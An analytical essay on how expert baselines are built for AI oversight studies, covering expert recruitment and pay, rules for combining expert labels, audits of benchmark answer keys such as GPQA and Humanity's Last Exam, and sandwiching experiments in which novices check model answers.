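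The more thorough solution is to choose the questions after choosing the expert. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the testing of an AI model, describes two sets of questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Virology experts developed and reviewed the Virology Capabilities Test. For the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, expert biologists answered subsets tailored to their own areas, and their median score was below 31%, according to SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. An expert's low score on questions from their own area is much stronger evidence that the questions are hard than a biologist's low score on questions from across the field.

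Tailoring the questions to each expert makes some comparisons harder. If every expert answers a different subset, an expert who scores 30% may have had harder questions than one who scores 40%. Measuring agreement between experts requires at least two experts for each subset, and they may not exist. If novices or a model answer the whole test while each expert answers only questions from her own specialty, part of the difference between their scores could come from the choice of questions. Comparing the groups question by question avoids this problem.

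Because the methods differ so much, readers learn very little from the word "expert" alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. For experts, developers must also give the specific domains of expertise, along with education or relevant professional experience. Readers of a results table could then tell ninety-two people with graduate degrees in any science from two virologists who work on the relevant family of viruses.

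### Competing with AI companies for experts

Researchers who study oversight now recruit from the same pool as AI companies, which hire professionals to write difficult questions and to grade and correct models' answers. In the CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) cites an analyst at the data firm PitchBook who estimates that this business is worth at least $17 billion. Mint reports that Mercor took on over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that a dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

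These are advertised maximums, and typical pay is lower. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS, gives an average of $111 an hour at Mercor and $31 for AI trainers generally. Both figures come from Mercor, whose chief executive also says that demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply. He has an interest in describing a shortage, although the rising rates are consistent with one.

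At $250 an hour, Rein's two hours per question would cost $500, and 600 questions would cost $300,000 instead of $120,000. At $400 an hour, the total would be $480,000. University groups could rarely afford that, so they may use smaller question sets or define "expert" more broadly.

Higher pay may also have weakened Rein's point that the best experts don't need the income. Dagens PS reports that one doctor told Fast Company the hourly rate equaled his medical salary. But several of the contractors Mint interviewed took the work because they had nothing better: a journalist who had lost a job of more than 20 years, an academic looking for a post, and an attorney filling slow months in her own practice. They may be excellent at what they do, but they are the experts with time to spare, and nobody has shown that they judge AI answers as well as colleagues who are too busy to apply.

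Experts also have other motives. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford, told CNN that she joined because patients will turn to AI for medical information and she wanted it to be accurate and safe. Her reason is similar to the intrinsic motivation Rein relied on.

The supply problem also gets worse as models improve, because it becomes harder to write questions they can't answer. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS reports that he has then watched ChatGPT produce the answer in half an hour.

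### Experts who use AI to answer

An expert who is paid to solve a problem is strongly tempted to use a chatbot that can solve it in half an hour. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, although it requires them to install time-tracking software. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects. One said that people used AI "all the time" and regularly lost the work because of it. Another said they had used AI themselves and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. These are a few anonymous accounts, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is among experts.

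The best available numbers concern ordinary online workers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from such workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI-generated responses. The share was higher, at 60%, among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. Specialists may be more conscientious than the average online worker, or they may simply be better at hiding it. One small hint comes from the survey itself, where nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI for part of their answers. (Nobody had told them not to.)

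Detecting AI use is mostly guesswork. The researchers who had noticed it relied chiefly on writing style and suspiciously fast work, and only five of the 44 had used automated detectors. An internal document that Cox obtained instructs reviewers on OpenAI projects to avoid detectors because they are unreliable, to look at the overall pattern of someone's work, and never to tell contractors what gave them away. One employer took screenshots at random, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from New Scientist. A worker quoted there said only the careless get caught, since anyone can ask a chatbot to avoid the usual signs.

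Real experts are harder to identify in a verification study, because a judge who clicks "accept" or "reject" leaves no prose to examine. A quick decision is ambiguous too, because an expert may recognize a wrong answer at once.

The damage depends on the expert's role. An expert who consults a good model when supplying labels may produce better labels on average. But if that model makes the same mistake as the one that wrote the answer, the error enters the ground truth, and a judge who catches it is marked wrong. The harm is more direct when experts are the judges. A chatbot is likely to approve answers that resemble its own, so experts who consult one will probably accept more wrong answers than they would alone. Novices who do the same will score about as well as the chatbot. The gap between the groups could then shrink even if the output format had no effect.

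Some research groups set explicit rules about AI use. *TasteVal* barred participants from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results, although they all worked with the same AI coding assistant. Enforcing a ban should be easier with twenty scientists than with ten thousand contractors, because a researcher can watch each scientist work over a video call. Experts who already have good jobs may not agree to that, however.

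## Can expert judgments serve as the ground truth?

Even an expert who works honestly, within her own field and without a chatbot, will get some hard questions wrong. If a researcher uses her verdicts as the ground truth, her mistakes enter the answer key, and judges who answer those items correctly are marked wrong. Researchers therefore usually collect at least two opinions on each item and need a rule for combining them into a label. The rule determines which items stay in the test and how many of the labels are wrong.

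### Rules for combining opinions

Recchia and colleagues used several rules to decide what counted as flawed in *FindTheFlaws*. For the surgery and Lojban answers, two reviewers marked every sentence that seemed untrue, illogical or misleading. A sentence counted as flawed if both marked it and as correct if neither did. If only one marked it, the researchers called it ambiguous and left it out of their tests. Law had three reviewers, so a sentence counted as flawed if at least two objected, ambiguous if one did, and correct if none did.

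| Material | Left out as ambiguous | Kept as flawed | Kept as correct | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 479 | 598 | 1,306 | 2,383 |
| Lojban | 308 | 1,102 | 528 | 1,938 |
| Evidence law | 58 | 92 | 104 | 254 |
| Contract law | 45 | 104 | 119 | 268 |

In surgery, the rule removed a fifth of all sentences. Some of the 479 removed sentences are presumably harmless ones that one doctor read too severely. Others probably contain a real error that only one doctor caught, and these would be especially useful for studying how well people catch errors. The rule also doesn't require the two reviewers to object for the same reason, so they may agree that a sentence is flawed but disagree about why.

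The medical exam questions already had an official key. The researchers excluded 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable because neither doctor had chosen the official answer, and they reported results only for the other 222. The two doctors chose the same answer on 60.8% of all 319 questions (about 194), but on only 51.8% of the 222 reliable ones (about 115). They therefore agreed on an answer other than the official one on about 79 of the 97 excluded questions. A majority vote of the two doctors and the key's author would have overturned the key on those questions.

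Expert labels look much safer in programming, where the two programmers agreed on 96.6% of the solutions and a third expert settled the 32 disputed cases. But it is apparently much easier to agree on whether a program works than on whether someone has explained it properly. The programmers also reviewed written arguments about each solution and found problems in 323 of the 648 that reached the right verdict. The researchers excluded those 323 from their main results.

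### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. They therefore agree in 74.5% of cases, and about 3% of the agreed labels are wrong (2.25 / 74.5). Keeping only the agreed items cuts the label error rate from 15% to about 3% but discards about a quarter of the items. The same calculation works for other rules for combining expert judgments.

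| Rule | Items that get a label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 100% | 15% |
| Two experts must agree | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 6.1% |
| Three experts must agree | 61.8% | 0.5% |

Recchia and colleagues called in a third expert on the code only when the first two disagreed. This gives the same result as a majority of three, because the third opinion matters only when the other two differ. The 6.1% error rate is an average over both kinds of item. The labels are wrong on 3% of the items where the first two experts agreed and on 15% of the items that the third expert settled. In practice the second rate will often be higher, because people tend to disagree about harder items.

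Differences in difficulty also make the filtered test easier. Suppose that half of the questions are so easy that every expert gets them right, and that each expert is right 70% of the time on the other half. Average accuracy is still 85%. Two experts will agree on all of the easy questions but on only 58% of the hard ones (0.49 + 0.09), so easy questions make up 63% of what the researcher keeps. A new expert of the same ability would be right on 85% of the full set but 89% of the filtered set. The labels are also worse than before, since nearly 6% of the agreed answers are wrong.

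Data from Recchia and colleagues can be compared with this arithmetic. Their two reviewers agreed on 168 of 204 surgery sentences (82.4%). Three other clinicians then judged the same sentences, and their majority vote matched the agreed label on 91.1% of the 168. The other 36 had no agreed label. If coin flips had supplied labels for those, the panel would have matched about half of them and scored about 84% on all 204.

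The panel's score of 91.1% is high, but lower than the simple model predicts. If two independent experts agree 82.4% of the time, each should be right about 90% of the time. A majority of three such experts should then match the agreed labels on about 96% of the sentences, which is above the 95% confidence interval for the panel's score (88.0% to 94.2%). The panel may have been less skilled than the reviewers, the sentences may have varied in difficulty, or the two reviewers may have made some of the same mistakes.

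### Experts who share a mistake

Shared mistakes are the most serious of these possibilities because they raise the agreement rate while making more of the agreed labels wrong, so a researcher who looked only at agreement would think the labels had improved. Experts in a field can make the same mistakes because they read the same textbooks and often train under the same people. If the mistakes of the two experts who are each right 85% of the time have a correlation of 0.5, both experts are wrong in 8.6% of cases and both are right in 78.6%. They agree 87% of the time, compared with 74.5% if their mistakes were independent, and about 10% of the agreed labels are wrong instead of 3%.

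*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports an extreme case from web design. Companies often run A/B tests, which randomly show each visitor one of two versions of a page and count how many visitors, for example, buy something. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of such tests looked at screenshots from 50 finished tests and picked the version they thought had won. The original page had won half of the tests. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, no better than a coin flip, and their most confident answers were right 49.3% of the time. A majority vote of all fifteen got 24 of the 50 right.

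Yet they agreed with one another fairly well. The average pair had a kappa of 0.53, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dooskin converts this kind of overlap into an effective number of independent opinions with the formula

effective experts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of experts and ρ measures how similar their answers to the same item are. With n = 15 and ρ = 0.54, the result is about 1.8. A hundred experts with the same ρ would still be worth only 1.84, so recruiting more people with the same beliefs adds almost nothing.

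Dooskin attributes this result to a folk theory that the practitioners share about which pages ought to win. The study comes from a company that sells predictions of A/B tests, and it acknowledges the conflict of interest and calls this result exploratory. More importantly, the practitioners were predicting an outcome, not checking an answer. A screenshot may not contain the information that decides what shoppers do, whereas the error in a faulty proof is on the page, so mathematicians checking proofs would probably do better. But the study does show that experts can agree strongly and still do no better than chance. It could show this only because the shoppers provided a ground truth that the experts had no part in making. If the researchers had used the experts' majority vote as the answer key, it would have been wrong about half the time despite a respectable agreement rate.

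The doctors who agreed with each other against the exam key on some 79 questions may be a milder example. The key may have been wrong, UK and US practice may differ, or the AI system may have misled both doctors. They had read GPT-4's long answer to each question before giving their evaluations, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-4 contradicted the key on 80% of them. If GPT-4's argument persuaded both doctors, the researchers dropped some of their most instructive items, wrong answers good enough to fool two physicians. The agreement rates alone can't show which explanation is correct.

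### What the experts see and hear before they judge

The same exam questions offer some evidence on how instructions affect labels. Before the last 170 questions, the doctors were told how poorly the model did on this set. The medical resident's agreement with the model then fell from 69.1% to 57.6% (p = .037), while the other doctors' agreement hardly changed.

The model's answers matched the key on about a fifth of the questions, and even the warned resident accepted far more than that. The share of questions that counted as reliable also rose, from 63.1% before the warning to 75.3% after it (p = .021). The questions before and after the warning were different, which may explain part of both changes. Still, one sentence in the instructions may have influenced which questions stayed in the dataset.

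It isn't obvious whether researchers should warn experts to expect errors. Experts who expect errors may look harder and find more of them, or they may reject good answers on suspicion. In a study that compares experts with novices, it is safer to tell both groups the same thing. If researchers warn only the experts who make the labels, a difference in suspicion could be mistaken for a difference in knowledge.

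Experts' labels can be more independent if the experts make their judgments before seeing other people's arguments or conclusions. The programmers in *FindTheFlaws* decided whether a program worked and supplied test cases before reading the arguments for and against it. Recchia and colleagues also kept reviewers from seeing each other's conclusions, except on five of the 55 surgery questions, where the primary reviewer could see the other's. Agreement on those five is weak evidence that the labels are right, since the primary reviewer may have deferred to the other.

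### From 65% to 74% on GPQA

Specialists validated one another's GPQA questions without knowing the intended answers. On the full, unfiltered set, they chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, so at worst 35% of the questions had a wrong answer or no clear one. Rein considers this estimate too harsh, because a sound question can be so hard that another specialist gets it wrong. His team read all of the validators' comments and found that in 25% of the disagreements, the validator had admitted a mistake or described how it happened. Counting these cases, about 9% of all questions, as agreement raises the rate to 74% and lowers the possible share of faulty questions to 26%.

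This correction relies on validators to admit their own mistakes. Some may have deferred too quickly to a writer who sounded sure, and others may have made mistakes they never noticed. The true share of faulty questions in the full set could therefore be above or below 26%, though Rein treats that figure as an upper limit.

The Diamond subset may contain unsound questions even though it leaves out every question with an unexplained disagreement, because a validator can choose the intended answer for a bad reason. Rein therefore estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. He suspects the figure is near the top of that range, but calls this an intuition. To measure it, he says, the writers and validators would have to compare their understanding of each question.

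How much the filter helps depends on the kind of error. GPQA questions have four options, so a validator who guesses will match a wrong answer key one time in four, and two guessing validators will both match it one time in sixteen. Few questions with a mistake peculiar to the writer would therefore pass the filter. But if the writer relied on a common misconception, which Rein thinks sometimes happens, validators who learned the same misconception will approve the question.

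Recchia and colleagues think that 74% may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI's o3 model reportedly scored 87.7% on the Diamond set, which would be difficult if more than 12.3% of the answers were wrong. But a model can match a wrong answer in the key if the mistake is predictable. Better evidence comes from their own validators, who rechecked the Diamond questions. The researchers set aside only seven of the 198 questions (3.5%) because their experts disagreed with the question writers, and one of the original GPQA validators had already doubted several of those seven. However, the new validators worked from the official explanation, which may have made them less likely to object.

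### Audits of answer keys

Later audits of other hard question sets found far more errors than that. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organization Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected edition released on June 12 fixed 135 problems and removed another 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. The June figure may also include less serious errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so few reviewers can have worked through many of them in full.

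Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, has a more peculiar weakness in how its questions were collected. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), who describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that contributors tested each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the organizers rejected the question if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed. There was also a $500,000 prize pool, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

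A model can miss a question because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers and models correctly answer 800 of the other 950, the organizers reject those 800 and keep the remaining 150, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. This raises the share of questions with wrong official answers from 5% to about 25% before any human reviews them. These numbers are invented, but the proportion of questions kept is close to the real one.

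Reviewers with graduate degrees then had to find the errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, later audited 321 of the chemistry and biology questions using one of those systems and some independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI then did its own check of a similar group of questions and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% under a stricter rule for dissenting experts. The estimated error rate therefore depends partly on how expert opinions are combined.

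The most extensive audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked each question and answer, the researchers compared the answer key with repeated attempts by several AI models, and their own experts made the final decision. Where a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections. The researchers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not decide about 689.

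Many of the revisions repaired notation or supplied a missing condition, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of the official answers were wrong. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass the initial check, the experts judged 36.8% of the answers wrong and 59.6% right. In engineering and the humanities, they mostly couldn't tell whether the answers were right.

One of the answers that Zhai and colleagues corrected was reasonable. The question concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the drafts would be accepted if the same model played both parts. The original answer was "not always," because rounding errors make two runs differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always," which is correct in theory. An engineer could still defend the original answer, and the main problem is that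 the question allows either one.

After the corrections, GPT-5.2's score on the whole text-only set rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the items whose question or answer had changed, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Zhai and colleagues see these gains as a sign that faulty items had understated the models' ability. They are probably largely right, but models also helped find the faults and sometimes suggested repairs. If the experts favoured the models' answer when unsure, scores would have risen even where the new key was no better than the old one.

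Agreement among several models doesn't show that their answer is correct either. When Dooskin had two models predict the results of the A/B tests, their predictions had a kappa of 0.74 with each other but only about 0.2 with the real results. The fifteen practitioners showed much the same pattern.

### What a faulty key does to the comparison

Wrong labels lower experts' measured accuracy more than novices'. Suppose experts judge 95% of AI answers correctly and novices 60%, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A judge is marked correct when both the judge and the label are right, or when both are wrong. The experts' measured accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, a drop of nine percentage points, and the novices' is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 58%, a drop of two.

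If e is the share of wrong labels, the measured gap between two groups is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. Here, the gap shrinks from 35 points to 28. The measured benefit of an output format shrinks by the same factor, so a researcher using an answer key with many wrong labels may miss a real effect.

Wrong labels can bias the comparison when they are related to the judges' own mistakes. If expert judges share a misconception with the experts who wrote the answer key, they gain a point each time it comes up, while a well-informed novice who looks up the right answer loses one. This makes the gap between the groups look larger than it is.

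### Scoring experts against labels they helped to make

The problem is worst when the expert judges also make the labels. If a researcher keeps only the items on which two experts agree, both experts automatically score 100% on those items, although by the arithmetic above 3% of their shared answers are wrong. Using the majority vote of three experts distorts the scores less. An expert who is right 85% of the time will match a majority that includes her own vote about 87% of the time.

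Recchia and colleagues had no separate expert for the code, so they scored one of two programmers against the other. This did little harm when the task was to judge whether a program worked, because the two rarely disagreed. It caused more trouble when the task was to find flaws in arguments that reached the right verdict by bad reasoning. Usually only one programmer had noticed a flaw, and the researchers used that person's comments as the ground truth and the other's as the expert baseline. The baseline scored 26.4%, lower than it might have otherwise, because it usually came from the programmer who had missed the flaw.

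A separate panel avoids this, as when the three clinicians judged the surgery sentences after the reviewers had finished. But it requires more experts, who are expensive and scarce, and it doesn't remove errors that the whole profession shares. Recruiting the panel from another country or school of thought would probably expose more of those errors than adding colleagues from the same department.

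If there are too few experts for a second panel, a researcher can use leave-one-out scoring, which compares each expert's judgments only with labels made from the other experts' judgments. If three experts are each right 85% of the time, and a label requires the other two to agree, each expert would score about 83%. This is slightly below their real accuracy because some of the labels are wrong. The researcher should score the novices against the same leave-one-out labels, since otherwise the two groups' scores would not be directly comparable.

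The best remedy is to use answers that someone can check without trusting an expert. Recchia and colleagues planted bugs in working programs and kept only those that made a program fail its original test cases. The failure proves that the program is wrong, whatever any programmer thinks. Passing the tests is weaker evidence that a program is right, because the tests may not cover every case. Recchia and colleagues also planted errors in mathematical solutions, but four of the corrupted solutions still reached the correct final answer. Anyone labeling solutions by the final answer alone would have marked those four as sound.

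Automatic grading is not always independent of expert judgment. A computer grades every FrontierMath answer by comparing it with one that a mathematician supplied, and Epoch AI still had to correct or remove 42% of the problems. Much of medicine and law has no automatic check, and the outcome of a case may not be known for years, if ever. Researchers in those fields can at least publish each expert's verdict alongside the final label and keep the disputed items. Zhai and colleagues did something like this with their 689 undecided questions, which they released with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

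## What does an expert ceiling measure?

Once researchers have labels they trust, they can score experts against those labels to set the ceiling for novices. They can then judge a gain in novices' scores by how much of the gap to experts it closes. A ten-point gain closes most of a twelve-point gap, but only a quarter of a forty-point gap.

### Gap recovered

The share of the gap that an output format closes is

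gap recovered = (aided novice accuracy − unaided novice accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided novice accuracy).

In the invented example with four cells, a new format raised novices from 60% to 70% and experts from 90% to 94%. The share of the gap recovered is 33% (10/30) if the ceiling is expert accuracy without the format, and 29% (10/34) if it is expert accuracy with the format.

Which ceiling to use depends on the decision. A hospital that pays specialists to check AI answers in the plain format might want to know how much of their advantage it would keep if generalists used the new format instead. For that, it needs the 33% figure. If it will adopt the new format anyway and only has to decide who should use it, it needs the 29% figure.

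With the second ceiling, a format can look better because it makes experts less accurate. Suppose the new format confuses experts and lowers their accuracy from 90% to 80%. The novices' ten-point gain is now half of the gap (10/20), a larger share than before. Readers can notice this only if the researcher publishes the accuracies along with the ratio.

The ratio is also unreliable when the gap is small. If novices score 85% and experts 90%, a two-point gain is 40% of the gap, but it could easily be due to chance in a study with a hundred judgments per group.

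### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested people on two tasks they did with help from a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model. The first task used questions from MMLU, drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The second used QuALITY questions about short stories of some 5,000 words. Reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

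Surge AI recruited five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, then another 100 without it or any other outside help. After each question they saw the right answer, which let them learn what kinds of questioning worked. Nobody overseeing a superhuman system would have that feedback. Because the unaided questions came second, any benefit from practice would have raised the unaided scores and made the assistant seem less helpful.

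The researchers then dropped the best unaided performer from each task. These two people scored 84% and 89% alone, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. Both also beat the model, so they did not fit the sandwiching design. The published averages therefore include only four people per task. Including the dropped performers would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
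|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result on each task. Individuals closed 55% of the gap to the expert figures on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY.

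The expert row is much less reliable than the rest of the table. The 90% for MMLU is the benchmark paper's hypothesized score for a committee of experts, which nobody had measured. If a real committee scored 85%, the gap recovered would be 65%, and if it scored 95%, 48%. The 93.5% for QuALITY was measured, but on a team of readers whose only advantage was unlimited time with the story.

Both expert figures also describe groups, so it may be fairer to compare them with the groups of four. By that comparison, the model's help closed 50% of the gap on MMLU and 83% on QuALITY.

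### Could people have simply copied the model?

These percentages don't show whether the participants checked anything, because on a multiple-choice task a person can copy the model's answer. Someone who copied the model's best answers would have recovered 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY without judging any of them. Studies therefore need to report this deference baseline alongside the ceiling. Bowman and colleagues' participants did beat the baseline, but this doesn't explain how.

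Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts for *Confirmation bias*. In the 399 MMLU conversations, people who answered correctly sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5 versus 5.6), and accuracy was highest when people sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

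The transcripts are only weak evidence for this explanation. People probably talk longer about harder questions, so long conversations could end in wrong answers more often even if the talking helped. But simple arithmetic makes the explanation more plausible. Suppose a person either knows an MMLU answer or guesses among the four options. An unaided score of 57.2% then means she knows about 43% of the answers. If she gives those herself and copies the model on the rest, and the model is right 57.2% of the time on those too, she will score about 76%, close to the participants' 75.4%.

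The close match is partly luck, because the model would probably do worse on questions that people don't know. Still, the whole gain on MMLU could have occurred without anyone catching a mistake by the model. This way of working also becomes less useful as models improve. Its advantage over the model alone is the share of questions the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate, which here is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18 points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the advantage would be about two points, and it would be zero if the model correctly answered every question the person knew.

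On QuALITY, by contrast, nobody could know the answers beforehand, and the reanalysis found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants reported asking the model for a quotation and then looking for it in the story, or searching the text for an unusual word the model had mentioned. The ten-point gain over the model is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's work, at least when they have the source in front of them.

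### People who did worse than the model

For its own experiments, *Confirmation bias* used questions that few participants could answer from memory. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one on each of contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5 freely. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

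The longer version of *Confirmation bias* reports that people were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, which was significantly better (p = .007). The study gives no expert accuracy for these questions, but if the expert ceiling were 90%, people would have closed 46% of the gap between their initial accuracy and that ceiling. Copying the model would have closed 57%. Whatever the ceiling, people got only four-fifths of the gain they could have had by copying the model, because the expert figure cancels out of that comparison.

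Yet the participants did catch some errors. Each of them faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got it right. On the 576 questions where the model was right, the overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants gave about 100 wrong answers, so they introduced more errors than they corrected. Not all of the 72 corrections showed skill at finding errors, since in 20 cases the model itself supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or put the answer together from several replies.

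Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%, while the other half scored 69%, clearly below the model. Those who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. This comparison was exploratory, but it matters because oversight is meant to catch errors, and overall accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

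The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions from the same four fields. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes on web research. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that they could look into to test its answer. The group with the list ended at 73% and the other at 74%, which was not a significant difference. The deference baseline was again 75%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. One participant explained that the AI had to be correct because nothing they found had specifically disputed its answer.

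An extra group of ten people used web search without any AI answer and reached 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, though ten people may be too few to generalize about search. The lower end of the gap needs to be defined as carefully as the ceiling. Suppose again that experts would score 90%. Novices who reach 74% then recover 54% of the gap if "unaided" means having no tools, as in the first experiment, where the starting point is 55%, but only 6% if it means having a search engine, where the starting point is 73%.

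### A ceiling below the floor

Recchia and colleagues measured expert performance directly for several of the datasets in *FindTheFlaws*. The last column of the table below shows the score a judge would get on the experts' items by always answering "correct" or always answering "flawed", whichever scores higher.

| Material | Experts | Best model, early 2025 | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
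| Medical exam questions | 57.7% | 84.2% | 72.1% |
| Surgery | 91.1% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| Law | 89.5% | 89.0% | 53.2% |
| Python programs | 98.4% | 97.2% | 50.1% |
| Arguments about programs | 92.2% | 89.7% | 66.5% |
| Lojban | 92.3% | 83.7% | 54.1% |

Outside clinicians judged GPT-4's long answers to 222 medical exam questions, with one clinician per question. They accepted 57 of the 62 correct answers (92%) but caught only 71 of the 160 flawed ones (44%). Their overall accuracy was 58%, while rejecting every answer, which takes no medical knowledge, would have scored 72%.

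The clinicians could tell correct answers from wrong ones, but they accepted far too many wrong ones. Rejecting every answer is a good strategy only for a judge who knows that most of them are wrong, and most are wrong here because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4 usually failed. Averaging the clinicians' accuracy on correct answers with their accuracy on wrong answers removes the effect of that choice. The clinicians then score 68%, compared with 50% for a judge who always gives the same verdict.

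However, 57.7% is useless as a ceiling. If novices scored 50% alone and 62% with a new format, they would have recovered 156% of the gap. A reader might conclude that the format had made laypeople better than doctors, even though both groups would have scored higher by calling every answer flawed. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, did much better on the same questions, accepting all of the correct answers and catching 78% of the flawed ones.

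The clinicians also had to say what was wrong with each flawed answer. As graded by a model, they named the same error as the reference expert in 34% of cases, compared with 66% for o3-mini. The reference is one doctor's opinion, and doctors often disagreed about these questions, so disagreement within the profession may explain part of the clinicians' low score.

### Lojban

Lojban is the only dataset in the table on which every model fell well short of the expert in early 2025. Each question was about which of two sentences was grammatical, and the expert judged, sentence by sentence, the models' arguments for one answer or the other. Recchia and colleagues recommend this material for future tests because models still had room to improve.

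The expert's lead came from an unexpected place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most accurate model, rejected 92% of the flawed sentences, slightly more than the expert's 87%. But it accepted only 70% of the correct sentences, while the expert accepted 99%. A researcher who cared only about the share of errors caught would have found no expert advantage at all. The expert was better at explaining the errors, with a matching explanation for 87% of the flawed sentences against 72% for the best model. (The expert worked on 181 sentences and the models on about a thousand, so small differences mean little.)

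No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with 2026 models. The nearest evidence comes from translation. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, on 21 constructed languages and described the models' overall performance as limited. They didn't measure how well human speakers translate the same sentences, and translating a sentence is a different task from finding a mistake in an argument about grammar. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests grammar in many languages, reports that most of 53 models performed close to chance at detecting grammatical errors, but that models have recently improved rapidly on languages with little available text.

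Even if the expert is still ahead, the lead may not last. Jeong and colleagues also trained a modest-sized open model on sentence pairs in eight constructed languages, including about 45,000 pairs for Lojban, and it improved at translating all eight. An expert ceiling that exists because nobody has trained a model on the subject could disappear quickly once somebody does.

### When models pass the experts

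Models have already outscored human experts on some well-known sets of questions, though the comparison is often less direct than it looks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond. Specialists agreed with GPQA's question writers 65% of the time, but that rate covers the full, unfiltered set, so comparing it with the model's score is unfair. The specialists' score on Diamond would also be misleading, because their agreement with the writers helped decide which questions went in.

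When a model scores 96% on 198 questions, the answer key may also be a limit. The model's answers differ from the key on about eight questions, and Recchia and colleagues' experts had doubts about seven. These may not be the same questions, but with so few left, a researcher would learn little from an expert ceiling of 97% or 98%.

These scores also measure how well models and experts answer questions, while an overseer has to check answers. When Recchia and colleagues gave models worked solutions to the Diamond questions, half of them flawed, o3-mini rejected 96% of the flawed solutions but accepted only 56% of the correct ones. Its 76% accuracy was the best of the five models they tested. They had no expert baseline for this task because hiring more specialists would have been too difficult and expensive. So even where models clearly beat experts at answering questions, they may not beat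 experts at checking answers.

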